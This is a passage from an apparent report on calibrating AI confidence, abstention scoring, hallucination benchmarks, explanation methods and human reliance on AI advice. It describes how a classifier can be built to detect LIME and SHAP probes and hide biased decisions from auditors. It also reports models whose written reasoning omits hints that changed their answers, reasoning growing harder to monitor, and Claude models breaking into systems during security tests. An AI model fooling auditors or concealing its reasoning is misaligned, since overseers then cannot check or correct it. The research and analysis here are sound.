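For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. A model that is 80% confident should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, but a model that is 60% confident should abstain, because its expected score from answering is −0.6. This is Chow's rule on a different scale, with an abstention a quarter as bad as an error. Thresholds of 50% and 90% require penalties of 1 and 9.

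Kalai and colleagues tested whether such scoring would favour a more careful system by adding a check to four models. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, compared its answers and abstained if they were inconsistent. The table shows accuracy under ordinary scoring, then the average score when the question stated a penalty of 1.

| Model | Accuracy, no check | Accuracy, with check | Penalty score, no check | Penalty score, with check |
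|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer would reject the check for every model if judging by accuracy alone, but adopt it for every model if wrong answers were penalized. The experiment doesn't show that developers would change their tests, or that training under the new scoring would produce well-calibrated models. Stating the rule was not enough on its own. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. At a penalty of 3, a score below zero means fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, although under the stated rule answering was worthwhile only above 75% confidence.

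### Learning what to do with unfamiliar questions

Fine-tuning can also directly teach a model how to respond when it doesn't know the answer. In this stage, developers train a pretrained model on a smaller set of example questions and answers, and some of the questions will concern things the model never learned in pretraining. It can't work out the right answers to these, but it can lower its loss by learning what kind of answer such questions usually get. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that the model then gives the same kind of answer to unfamiliar questions after training.

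"Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate", a 2024 paper led by Katie Kang, tested how the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 responds to unfamiliar questions. In one experiment, the model was fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions. The right answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while the right answers to unfamiliar ones were split evenly between B and C. The less familiar a new question was, the closer the model came to putting 50% probability on each of B and C. A model trained with all four letters equally common drifted towards 25% each. Kang had also led a 2023 study which found that image networks drift towards the best single guess they could make without seeing the input. In a fine-tuned language model, the default guess depends only on the unfamiliar training examples, so developers can change it by relabelling them.

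In an experiment with trivia questions, the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know". The model then gave this response more often as new questions became less familiar. When the researchers instead assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels without regard to familiarity, the model gave the response about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

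Rewards had a similar effect. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a blind guess among four options scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. When abstaining also scored −3, guessing was the better choice, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, the model abstained on them instead. This experiment supports Kalai and colleagues' view of incentives by changing the training itself, but it tested only one small model, on questions of the same type as the training examples.

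### High accuracy with frequent guessing

The company Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, built a test that penalises guesses. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Its main score, the index, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining neither gains nor loses points. Its hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model did not answer correctly:

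hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

At the launch in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index score, only slightly above zero. Grok 4 had the highest accuracy but a lower index score. A smaller model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, had the lowest hallucination rate, a little under 30%. The rates of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high.

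According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 now leads on both accuracy, at 79%, and the index, at 67. The two versions of the test are not directly comparable, but the newer one dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the progress since 2025 is real. This progress is also unlikely to come from models memorising the tenth of the questions that Artificial Analysis published, because scores on the published and secret questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

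Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly and scored 67 on the index, so it answered 79 − 67 = 12% wrongly. It failed to answer 21% correctly, so its hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57%. The most accurate model on the test thus gives a wrong answer more often than not when it lacks the right one. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%.

Neither measure is enough to choose a model. The table compares Fable 5.2 with two invented models, using the three penalties from Kalai and colleagues' experiment. A penalty of 1 gives the index.

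| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or none | Hallucination rate | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Cautious model | 60 | 4 | 36 | 10% | 56 | 48 | 24 |
| Mostly silent model | 10 | 1 | 89 | 1% | 9 | 7 | 1 |

The model that declines to answer most questions has the lowest hallucination rate but is nearly useless. Fable 5.2 is the best choice when a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good (a penalty of 1), but the cautious model is better at a penalty of 3. At a penalty of 9, using Fable 5.2 would be worse than not using it, unless it abstained more often when told the penalty.

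### Three ways to get a confidence figure

Declining to answer is a yes-or-no signal, but a user who wants to set a threshold for accepting answers needs a number. There are three common ways to get one from a language model. The user can use the probabilities the model gives to its tokens, the words and word fragments it writes one at a time. The user can also ask the model to state how confident it is, or ask it the same question several times and count how often the answers agree.

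Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, compared them on 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions. The responses came from up to 20 models with downloadable weights, which could reason at length before answering.

Token probabilities were least useful in models fine-tuned to follow instructions, many of which put nearly all the probability on one option whether or not it was right. Temperature scaling can't fix this, because the scores no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. One of the methods also gave long answers very low confidence, because it multiplied together the confidence for every token. A 1,000-token answer with 99% confidence in each token would score about 0.004%, even if it was right.

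Stated confidence did little better. The instruction-tuned models repeatedly gave the same few high figures, which had no visible relation to accuracy. Some models trained to reason at length did slightly better, notably OpenAI's gpt-oss family.

Confidence measured by agreement between answers was well calibrated across models and subjects. It was the share of ten sampled responses that reached the same answer, so seven matching responses meant 70% confidence. This method works when a model that lacks a fact makes a different guess each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. Like an ensemble, it fails when every run makes the same mistake. It also requires generating ten responses instead of one and checking whether they mean the same thing, which is easy for a number or a multiple-choice option but hard for a page of medical advice.

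### Too sure on hard questions, too unsure on easy ones

Stated confidence is nevertheless the easiest of the three to obtain and the only one that users can read. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) preregistered their analysis plan and tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88%, but 79% of their answers were right. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school entrance test, where their accuracy was 58.6%, and mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

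Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers designed one where they could vary difficulty alone. Each question gives a person's sex and current age and asks the model to guess the age of death and give the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true probability comes from US life tables. The models' average stated probability was 34.2% for the one-year range, where the true figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where the true figure was 92.0%.

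The same pattern occurs in people, and it arises whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, was an extreme case. Its overconfidence rose almost one point for every point of added difficulty, so its confidence must have hardly changed. The five reasoning models did far better than the other six. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the others, and their average calibration error was 3.7%, compared with 15.0%.

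These results are more favourable to stated confidence than Müller and colleagues' are, partly because the tasks were different. The difficulty of a life-expectancy question is obvious from the question itself, since a one-year range is harder to hit than a 20-year one. The uncertainty is also mostly aleatoric, because nobody knows when a stranger will die. A model can therefore do well on these questions without being able to detect gaps in its own knowledge.

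Models judge difficulty less well when it is less obvious. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found that models taking a graduate economics exam could identify the hardest tasks, but their difficulty ratings for the rest barely tracked their success. Adding a red herring hurt performance most on problems the models had rated as easy.

### Confidence that ignores the answer

A confidence estimate can score well on standard measures even if it doesn't depend on the answer the model gave. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) show this in *Calibration Is Not Enough* by simulating questions that range evenly from impossible to trivial, and an estimator that reports only how often the model gets each question right. The estimator gave right and wrong answers to the same question the same confidence, yet its calibration error was 0.01 and its AUROC for ranking right answers above wrong ones was 0.83.

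Xia and colleagues then tested ten real methods on 11 models. Rewording the instructions or the answer rarely changed the confidence, which is desirable, but changing the answer's meaning often didn't change it either. They measured this with a sensitivity score, which is zero if confidence differs no more between answers with different meanings than between paraphrases of one answer. On a set of science questions, stated confidence scored 0.03, the probability of the answer's tokens scored 0.17, and the best method scored only 0.21.

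One method scored zero because it uses the model's internal signals at the end of the question, before the model answers. A small classifier, trained on questions the model had got right or wrong, converts these signals into a probability. This method was among the best calibrated, with an error of 6% on the science questions and 8% on PopQA, a set of factual questions, compared with 15% and 61% for stated confidence. Models thus contain information about which questions they can answer that their stated confidence does not reflect. Internal circuits that signal a familiar name may be one source of this information.

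An estimate like this is good enough for deciding whether to pass a question to a person, but it cannot help anyone choose between two answers to the same question or notice when a normally reliable model has made a mistake. The small classifier was also trained on questions from the same collections, so its low error does not show how accurate it would be on other subjects.

### Medical questions with something missing

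Recognising that information is missing matters most where a wrong answer could injure someone, as in medicine. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 500 four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams, after replacing the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The models differed widely in how often they chose the replacement, and some kept selecting one of the three wrong options with high confidence.

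The replacement option makes this test somewhat unfair, because the question still contains enough information to answer it and only the correct answer is missing from the list. A doctor who knew the right treatment would want to choose "none of these". The results therefore show that some models will confidently pick a wrong option when the correct one is not listed, which is a little different from failing to notice missing information about a patient.

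A second experiment kept the options unchanged and added warnings that the details might be incomplete. Accuracy hardly changed. GPT-5, the most accurate model, scored between 82% and 84% and was slightly underconfident throughout. The older GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were overconfident.

Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and checked whether newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, asked for more details or qualified their advice. Four AI judges graded the responses, and two independent doctors graded a sample of 50 of the responses without knowing which model had written them. The AI judges rated 66% to 84% of the sample appropriate, depending on the judge, while the two doctors rated 52% and 70% appropriate.

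Many of the deletions did not work as intended. Of the 33 different messages in the sample, 24 broke off mid-word, an obvious clue that something was missing, and 14 could still be answered. Among the responses to clinical questions that had actually lost necessary information, the doctors' figures were 46% and 68%, while the AI judges averaged 79%. The sample is small, but it suggests that developers who use AI judges to measure caution will overestimate it.

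### Whether trained calibration carries over

Developers can also train a model to state better probabilities. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model trained this way on mathematics stays calibrated on other subjects. Before reasoning, the model estimates how likely it is to solve the problem, and training compares this estimate with the model's success rate over several attempts. After answering, it estimates how likely that answer is to be right, and training compares this estimate with 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

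The reward for each figure is 1 minus the squared difference. If an answer has probability q of being right and the model states p, the expected penalty is

q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p²

which is lowest when p = q, so the model earns most by stating the true probability. A further reward for right answers stops it from giving wrong answers with low confidence, which would otherwise score well.

The table shows the calibration error of the second figure for models with 7 and 30 billion parameters. All the additional training used mathematics problems. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and TriviaQA and SimpleQA contain factual questions.

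| Model and training | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before | 20.8% | 41.9% | 27.6% | 72.0% |
| 7B, rewarded for accuracy only | 21.1% | 60.9% | 31.7% | 78.9% |
| 7B, CALIBER | 2.8% | 9.3% | 8.2% | 29.6% |
| 30B, before | 13.7% | 24.8% | 29.8% | 88.7% |
| 30B, rewarded for accuracy only | 16.2% | 40.0% | 41.8% | 94.2% |
| 30B, CALIBER | 2.2% | 2.5% | 11.1% | 39.9% |

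Rewarding accuracy alone made calibration worse on every set of questions, as one would expect from Kalai and colleagues' argument. CALIBER improved calibration on every set, including subjects not included in the additional training, and reduced accuracy in mathematics by less than two percentage points.

Matching each figure to the right target helped this transfer. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, the 30B model's error rose from 2.5% to 14.3% on GPQA and from 11.1% to 25.6% on TriviaQA.

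Lower calibration error did not always make the confidence estimates more useful. On GPQA, the 7B model's AUROC was 0.585, barely better than chance, so the model had become less confident overall, but its confidence barely distinguished wrong answers from right ones. The 30B model's AUROC was 0.731 on GPQA and 0.857 on TriviaQA, high enough that a system could use its confidence to refer many of its mistakes to a person.

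Both models did worst on SimpleQA, where they answered only about 5% of the questions correctly. After training for accuracy alone, the 30B model had a calibration error of 94.2%, which implies an average confidence of about 99%. CALIBER reduced that confidence to about 45%, which is still about nine times the share of correct answers.

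## Whether explanations show that a model is wrong

Proponents of explanation expect people to catch many confident errors by reading the model's reasons, as doctors did with the rule about asthma and pneumonia. This works only if the explanation is faithful to how the model reached its output and a reader can tell from it that something is wrong. The evidence differs for post hoc methods, a model's own stated reasons, studies of its internal workings, and models simple enough to read.

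### How LIME and SHAP score a feature

LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017) are two of the best-known post hoc methods. Both alter an input many times, record how the model's output changes, and give each feature a score for its contribution to that one output. Neither needs access to the model's internals.

Suppose a network uses two features, age and years in the current job, to estimate the chance that an applicant will repay a loan. The applicant is 60 and has had the same job for 35 years. We compare this applicant with a typical young applicant, who is 22 and has been in the job for one year. Combining each age with each job length gives four inputs.

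| Age | Years in job | Estimated chance of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 35 | 90% |
| 60 | 1 | 60% |
| 22 | 35 | 70% |
| 22 | 1 | 50% |

SHAP uses a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It starts from the young applicant, switches the features to the older applicant's values in every possible order, and averages the change that each feature makes. Switching age adds 10 points if it comes first (50% to 60%) and 20 if it comes last (70% to 90%). The scores are

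age: (10 + 20) / 2 = 15 points

years in job: (20 + 30) / 2 = 25 points

They add up to 40 points, the whole difference between the two applicants.

LIME fits a simple linear formula g to the outputs of the network f. It minimises

Σ π(x′) × [f(x′) − g(x′)]²

over the altered inputs x′, plus a penalty for complexity. The weight π(x′) is larger for inputs closer to the real one. If the real applicant has a weight of 1, each mixture 0.5 and the young applicant 0.25, and the penalty is left out, the formula gives about 17 points to age and 27 to years in the job.

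One of the four inputs is impossible, because nobody aged 22 has had a job for 35 years. The training data included no such person, so the network's 70% is an extrapolation. If the network had output 20% instead, SHAP would have given 40 points to age and none to years in the job, and LIME would have given 50 to age and 10 to years in the job. Every real applicant would have received the same estimate but a different explanation.

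### Explanations built on impossible inputs

Impossible inputs are common in practice. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes that KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, replaces some of the input's values with values from other examples, while LIME changes each feature independently. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, added random noise of this kind to five numerical features in US census records. About 73% of the altered records broke a physical limit, such as by having a negative age or a working week of more than 168 hours. Two of the features, capital gains and capital losses, are zero for most people. Symmetrical noise makes a zero negative half the time, so these two features alone would make about three quarters of the records impossible. Preserving the correlations between features did not help.

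Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a dishonest developer could exploit this. They trained a detector to tell real inputs from altered ones, then built a classifier with two parts:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) otherwise

The classifier f based its decisions on race or sex alone, and ψ was a harmless classifier that used an unrelated "decoy" feature. Real people got f's biased decisions, but LIME and SHAP mostly measured ψ. The table shows how often the decoy replaced race or sex as the most important feature.

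| Data | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants in Florida, scored for risk of reoffending | 100% | 84% |
| Crime in US communities | 100% | 100% |
| German loan applicants | 91% | 85% |

The classifiers built to fool LIME made exactly the same predictions on real cases as the biased originals, while those built to fool SHAP matched them in only 75% to 91% of cases. SHAP was also harder to fool with two decoys, because its scores must add up to a fixed total and it still assigned part of that total to race.

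The attack requires a developer who intends to deceive. The developer must also guess which method the auditor will use, because the classifiers built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. A network built without that intent can still have a milder form of the problem, because training hardly constrains its output on impossible inputs.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends altering inputs only in realistic ways, but generating realistic alterations usually requires another model, which somebody must also check. LIME deletes words from text at random, which often leaves broken sentences. *LIME-LLM* (2026) has a language model fill the gaps with fluent alternatives, and reports that this makes the explanations more faithful.

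But using realistic inputs doesn't settle which explanation is right. When Burger changed the method for drawing the altered census records, the feature scores changed, but the simple formula's agreement with the model on new inputs did not change as much. An auditor could not have used that agreement to choose between the explanations.

### Searching for a false cue that nobody knows about

Nobody had planned for the white dog or the pneumonia network's metal token. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal such a cue to someone who isn't looking for it. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, after pasting a hospital tag onto every training image of a child who had not reached puberty. In other versions the cue was stripes or a blurred background.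 They also used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

The researchers counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other images changed its answer to the cued class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time. They tested four kinds of heat map, which mark the pixels that most affect the output; a method called TCAV, which measures how much a network depends on a concept that the user names; and a method that lists the most influential training examples. They did not test LIME or SHAP.

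When the tag was in the picture, the heat maps of faulty networks mostly marked it. For the hand X-rays, their similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But the maps of sound networks, which did not use the tag, also marked it, with a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61. For the dog photographs, the two ranges largely overlapped, at 0.71 to 0.88 for faulty networks and 0.73 to 0.81 for sound ones. None of the maps reliably revealed the blurred background.

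A user who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it, where no map can mark the tag. On untagged hand X-rays, three of the four kinds of map still looked quite different for faulty and sound networks (a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39). But a hospital normally has one network and no sound copy to compare it with.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. People who had not been warned about false cues gave the faulty classifier a median of 4 when they saw only its predictions. The median fell to 3 when they saw any of the explanations, which was not low enough to count as rejecting it. Among people who had been warned, only those using TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2.

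The title of *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) states that some post hoc explanations may be effective for this purpose after all. Later work has had more success by looking beyond a single output. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by a patch that the researchers had added to training images. A heat map of a misclassified picture without the patch could not show the problem, but tracing the error back to the training images could. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes another approach, which groups the heat maps of many images so that a person can see when a network repeatedly uses the same odd strategy.

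*UNMASK* (2026) tests a suspected cue more directly, by examining texts in which the cue is present but points to the wrong answer. Suppose we suspect that a film-review classifier treats a famous director's name as a sign of praise. If it labels 30% of the negative reviews that mention the director as positive, but only 10% of the other negative reviews, it probably relies on the name. This test requires labelled examples and the ability to run the model, as Shen's behavior certificates do, but it doesn't require an explanation of any single output.

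Even a faithful score can wrongly suggest that a model is flawed. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that LIME, SHAP and many other methods assign importance to variables with no statistical link to the right answer. Suppose a scanner brightens both the lungs and the background in some images. A good network might subtract the background brightness to measure the lungs accurately. The background would then get a high score even though it has no statistical link to disease, and a doctor could easily mistake that score for evidence of a shortcut.

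Heat maps can also differ between models that perform equally well. *Signal or noise* compared networks that read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Maps from networks that differed only in their random seeds had an average correlation of 0.52. Each map may still have been faithful to its own network, since D'Amour and colleagues found that such networks can differ in what they learn. But a doctor could not use one of these maps to learn which part of the trace matters medically.

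### Why a score may not predict behaviour

People often read a feature's score as a prediction. If income has a positive score, they expect a higher income to improve the applicant's chances. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference can be no better than guessing for a family of methods that includes SHAP. These methods are "complete", meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of comparison inputs. They are also "linear", meaning that if a model adds up separate terms for its features, each feature's score depends only on its own term.

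The problem appears even with one feature. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance of approval at an income of $20,000, the comparison value, and 70% at the applicant's income of $60,000. Completeness fixes the score for income at +40 percentage points, whether the chance of approval rises steadily and keeps rising past $60,000, or peaks at 80% at $50,000 and then falls, so that a small pay rise would hurt the applicant.

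The theorem covers any yes-or-no question about how the output responds to small changes in a feature. For a method that answers such questions from the scores alone,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

where sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of a correct "yes" and specificity the guaranteed chance of a correct "no". Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The result assumes that the model could be almost any function made of linear pieces, which is true of ReLU networks of reasonable size. It is about guarantees in the worst case, so it leaves open whether the scores work for the networks that people actually train.

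Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether explanation methods could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP did close to no better than guessing in almost every case. On tables of data, LIME and simple measures of the output's slope sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing, but scoring single pixels was a hard test because one pixel rarely matters much.

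They recommend changing the feature and running the model again. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and a user wants to know whether moving one feature by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random trials would detect such an effect at least 92% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of trials needed rises steeply with the number of features that may act together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features. The user must also know which features to try, and this was the difficulty with black-box testing of the pneumonia networks.

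### A model's own account of its reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is much easier to read than a list of scores. To test whether it is faithful, researchers can add something to the prompt that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

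At such rates, reasoning that mentions no hint is weak evidence that the answer didn't depend on one. Suppose hints decide 20 of 100 answers and the reasoning mentions the hint in 5 of those 20. Of the 95 answers with no mention of a hint, 15 still depend on one. Finding no mention therefore lowers the probability that a hint decided the answer only from 20% to about 16%.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked separately whether it is shorter. Even if it argues well for both answers, at least one of the arguments must be wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes such inconsistencies and finds that models trained to reason at length are generally more faithful but "still not entirely faithful". *Lie to Me* (2026)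 cites a similar comparison, limited to one type of hint, in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones.

*Lie to Me* also describes a test of the reasoning that doesn't use hints. Researchers cut the written reasoning short or insert a mistake, then let the model finish. If the answer stays the same, the written steps probably did not determine it. According to *Lie to Me*, the results depend on the task as well as the model, so a good result on mathematics is weak evidence about medical advice.

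The newest evidence suggests that written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. A model that can work out an answer internally has less need to write down its steps. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither finding measures how often models admit to using hints, so neither can be compared directly with the 2025 figures.

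### A circuit for familiar names

Researchers who study a model's internals can look for such unwritten steps. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces one cause of invented answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. The researchers found a circuit, active by default, that makes the model decline to answer. When the model recognises a name, other features suppress this circuit and the model answers.

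The mechanism fails when a name is familiar but the model lacks the particular fact requested. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known computer scientist, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. His name had apparently switched off the default refusal. Other researchers found similar signals in Gemma 2, a small Google model. By altering these signals, they could make the model refuse questions about familiar people or invent details about unfamiliar ones.

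This explanation is better than the model could be expected to write itself, and the experiments on Gemma 2 show that such signals affect the answer. But the signal for a familiar name is not enough to warn of error, because it is present both when the model answers correctly about a famous person and when it invents something. A useful monitor would also have to detect whether the model had found the specific fact.

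Researchers have traced individual mechanisms, but this has not given them an account of a whole model. Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to fully understand how neural networks work, but now prioritizes research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Amodei's hope for a scan that would check a whole model for faults depended on something closer to the original aim of full understanding.

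The newer tools translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them in its products. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They are also useful after something has gone wrong. When Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests in 2026, the team helped investigate why. Investigators in such cases already know that the behaviour was wrong and which actions to examine, but a doctor reading a confident diagnosis from an AI system doesn't know whether it is wrong or where to look for a mistake.

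### Models that are their own explanation

Rudin and other advocates of interpretable models see the failures of LIME and SHAP as a further reason to build readable models instead. The trick that fooled LIME would not work on a readable model, because anyone could read the rule that used race. But Slack and colleagues cite research showing that bias can be hard to detect even in a completely transparent model, since a harmless-looking feature such as a postcode may be closely correlated with race.

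The accuracy lost by using a readable model depends mainly on the data. On tables whose columns have a clear meaning, there is often no loss. In 2019, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested an improved version of the curve-based design that Caruana's team had used for pneumonia. It predicted income from census records with an AUROC of 0.928, against 0.927 for XGBoost, a leading method whose models are hard to read. It did at least as well as XGBoost on the other four datasets, which covered heart disease, breast cancer, lost customers and credit fraud. Nori and colleagues were testing their own method, and on only five datasets, but the results agree with Rudin's experience.

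LIME also did best on tabular data in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments, probably because the networks had learned fairly simple functions. Post hoc explanation therefore seems to work best where a readable model could often have replaced the network.

For images, the usual compromise is a partly readable network. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues (2020) trained networks to identify named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and to predict the answer from those concepts alone. These networks graded arthritis in knee X-rays as accurately as an ordinary network. In identifying 200 species of bird, their error rate was 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. A doctor can check and correct the concepts but cannot see how the network gets them from the pixels, and a hospital tag on the X-ray could influence that step.

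A readable model can replace a large language model only in narrow tasks, such as sorting messages by topic, where counting particular words may be enough.

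## What confidence scores and explanations do to people's decisions

The doctors who recognised the danger in the asthma rule had time to study it and knew the medicine behind it. But most confidence scores and explanations go to someone who has to decide a single case, often quickly. A score or explanation improves that decision only if it leads the person to accept a correct output or reject a wrong one. Researchers call doing both "appropriate reliance".

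Counting how often people follow the system does not measure this. The table gives invented results for 100 yes-or-no decisions, 75 of which the system gets right.

| | Output only | Output with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right output accepted | 60 | 64 |
| Right output rejected | 15 | 11 |
| Wrong output accepted | 10 | 19 |
| Wrong output rejected | 15 | 6 |
| Agreement with the system | 70 | 83 |
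| Correct decisions | 75 | 70 |

With the explanation, people agree with the system 13 more times but make five more mistakes.

### Advice on used-car prices

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Each person saw 16 listings, and the advice was right 75% of the time. Half the participants also read the model's explanation.

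Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about three percentage points. When the advice was right, people followed it 74.6% of the time with an explanation and 69.9% without one. When it was wrong, they overrode it 37.7% of the time with an explanation and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain came from people agreeing with the advice more often, which helps when the advice is right three times out of four, and not from their detecting errors better.

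Half of the participants also saw what the model had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. Seeing these conclusions made them more willing to follow the model's advice, whether it was right or wrong. The effect appeared when the two conclusions matched, even though the researchers had chosen the listings so that matching conclusions were no more reliable than conflicting ones.

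More agreement would do harm if new conditions made the system wrong often enough. If the system is right in a share a of cases, then

share of correct decisions = a × (share of right advice followed) + (1 − a) × (share of wrong advice overridden)

People who saw only the overall advice followed 67.8% of right advice and overrode 43.8% of wrong advice. People who saw the full display followed 77.4% of right advice and overrode 35.4% of wrong advice. If these rates stayed the same, the full display would make decisions worse whenever less than about 47% of the advice was right. If 30% of it were right, for example, people would decide correctly 48% of the time with the full display and 51% of the time with only the overall advice.

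### Clinicians and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on whether explanations expose a known fault in an AI model. The researchers gave 457 clinicians in 13 US states descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One of these models predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

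About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps. For the biased models, these maps correctly revealed the fault by marking irrelevant features, such as low bone density. The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and the table shows changes from that baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

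The heat maps' apparent benefit with the biased models was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the maps may have helped somewhat. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice such obvious faults. Clinicians may have missed them because a heat map only marks a place on the image, so someone who sees a highlighted bone must first work out what the model might have used it for. The asthma rule was an explicit claim, and doctors could see that it was dangerous to act on. Clinicians might also look more carefully at a real patient's X-ray than in an online survey like this one.

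Citations are easier to interpret, but they can mislead too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians questions about skin disease, then showed them an AI system's answers and sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They also rated whether the sources supported each answer. When a physician had been right and the system was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the system, but in only 8 of 23 if one did.

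The numbers are small, and the physicians' own ratings defined the two groups, so something else about the questions may explain part of the difference. All the physicians saw the sources, so the study can't show how much of the overall gain came from the answers alone.

### Confidence displays compared with explanations

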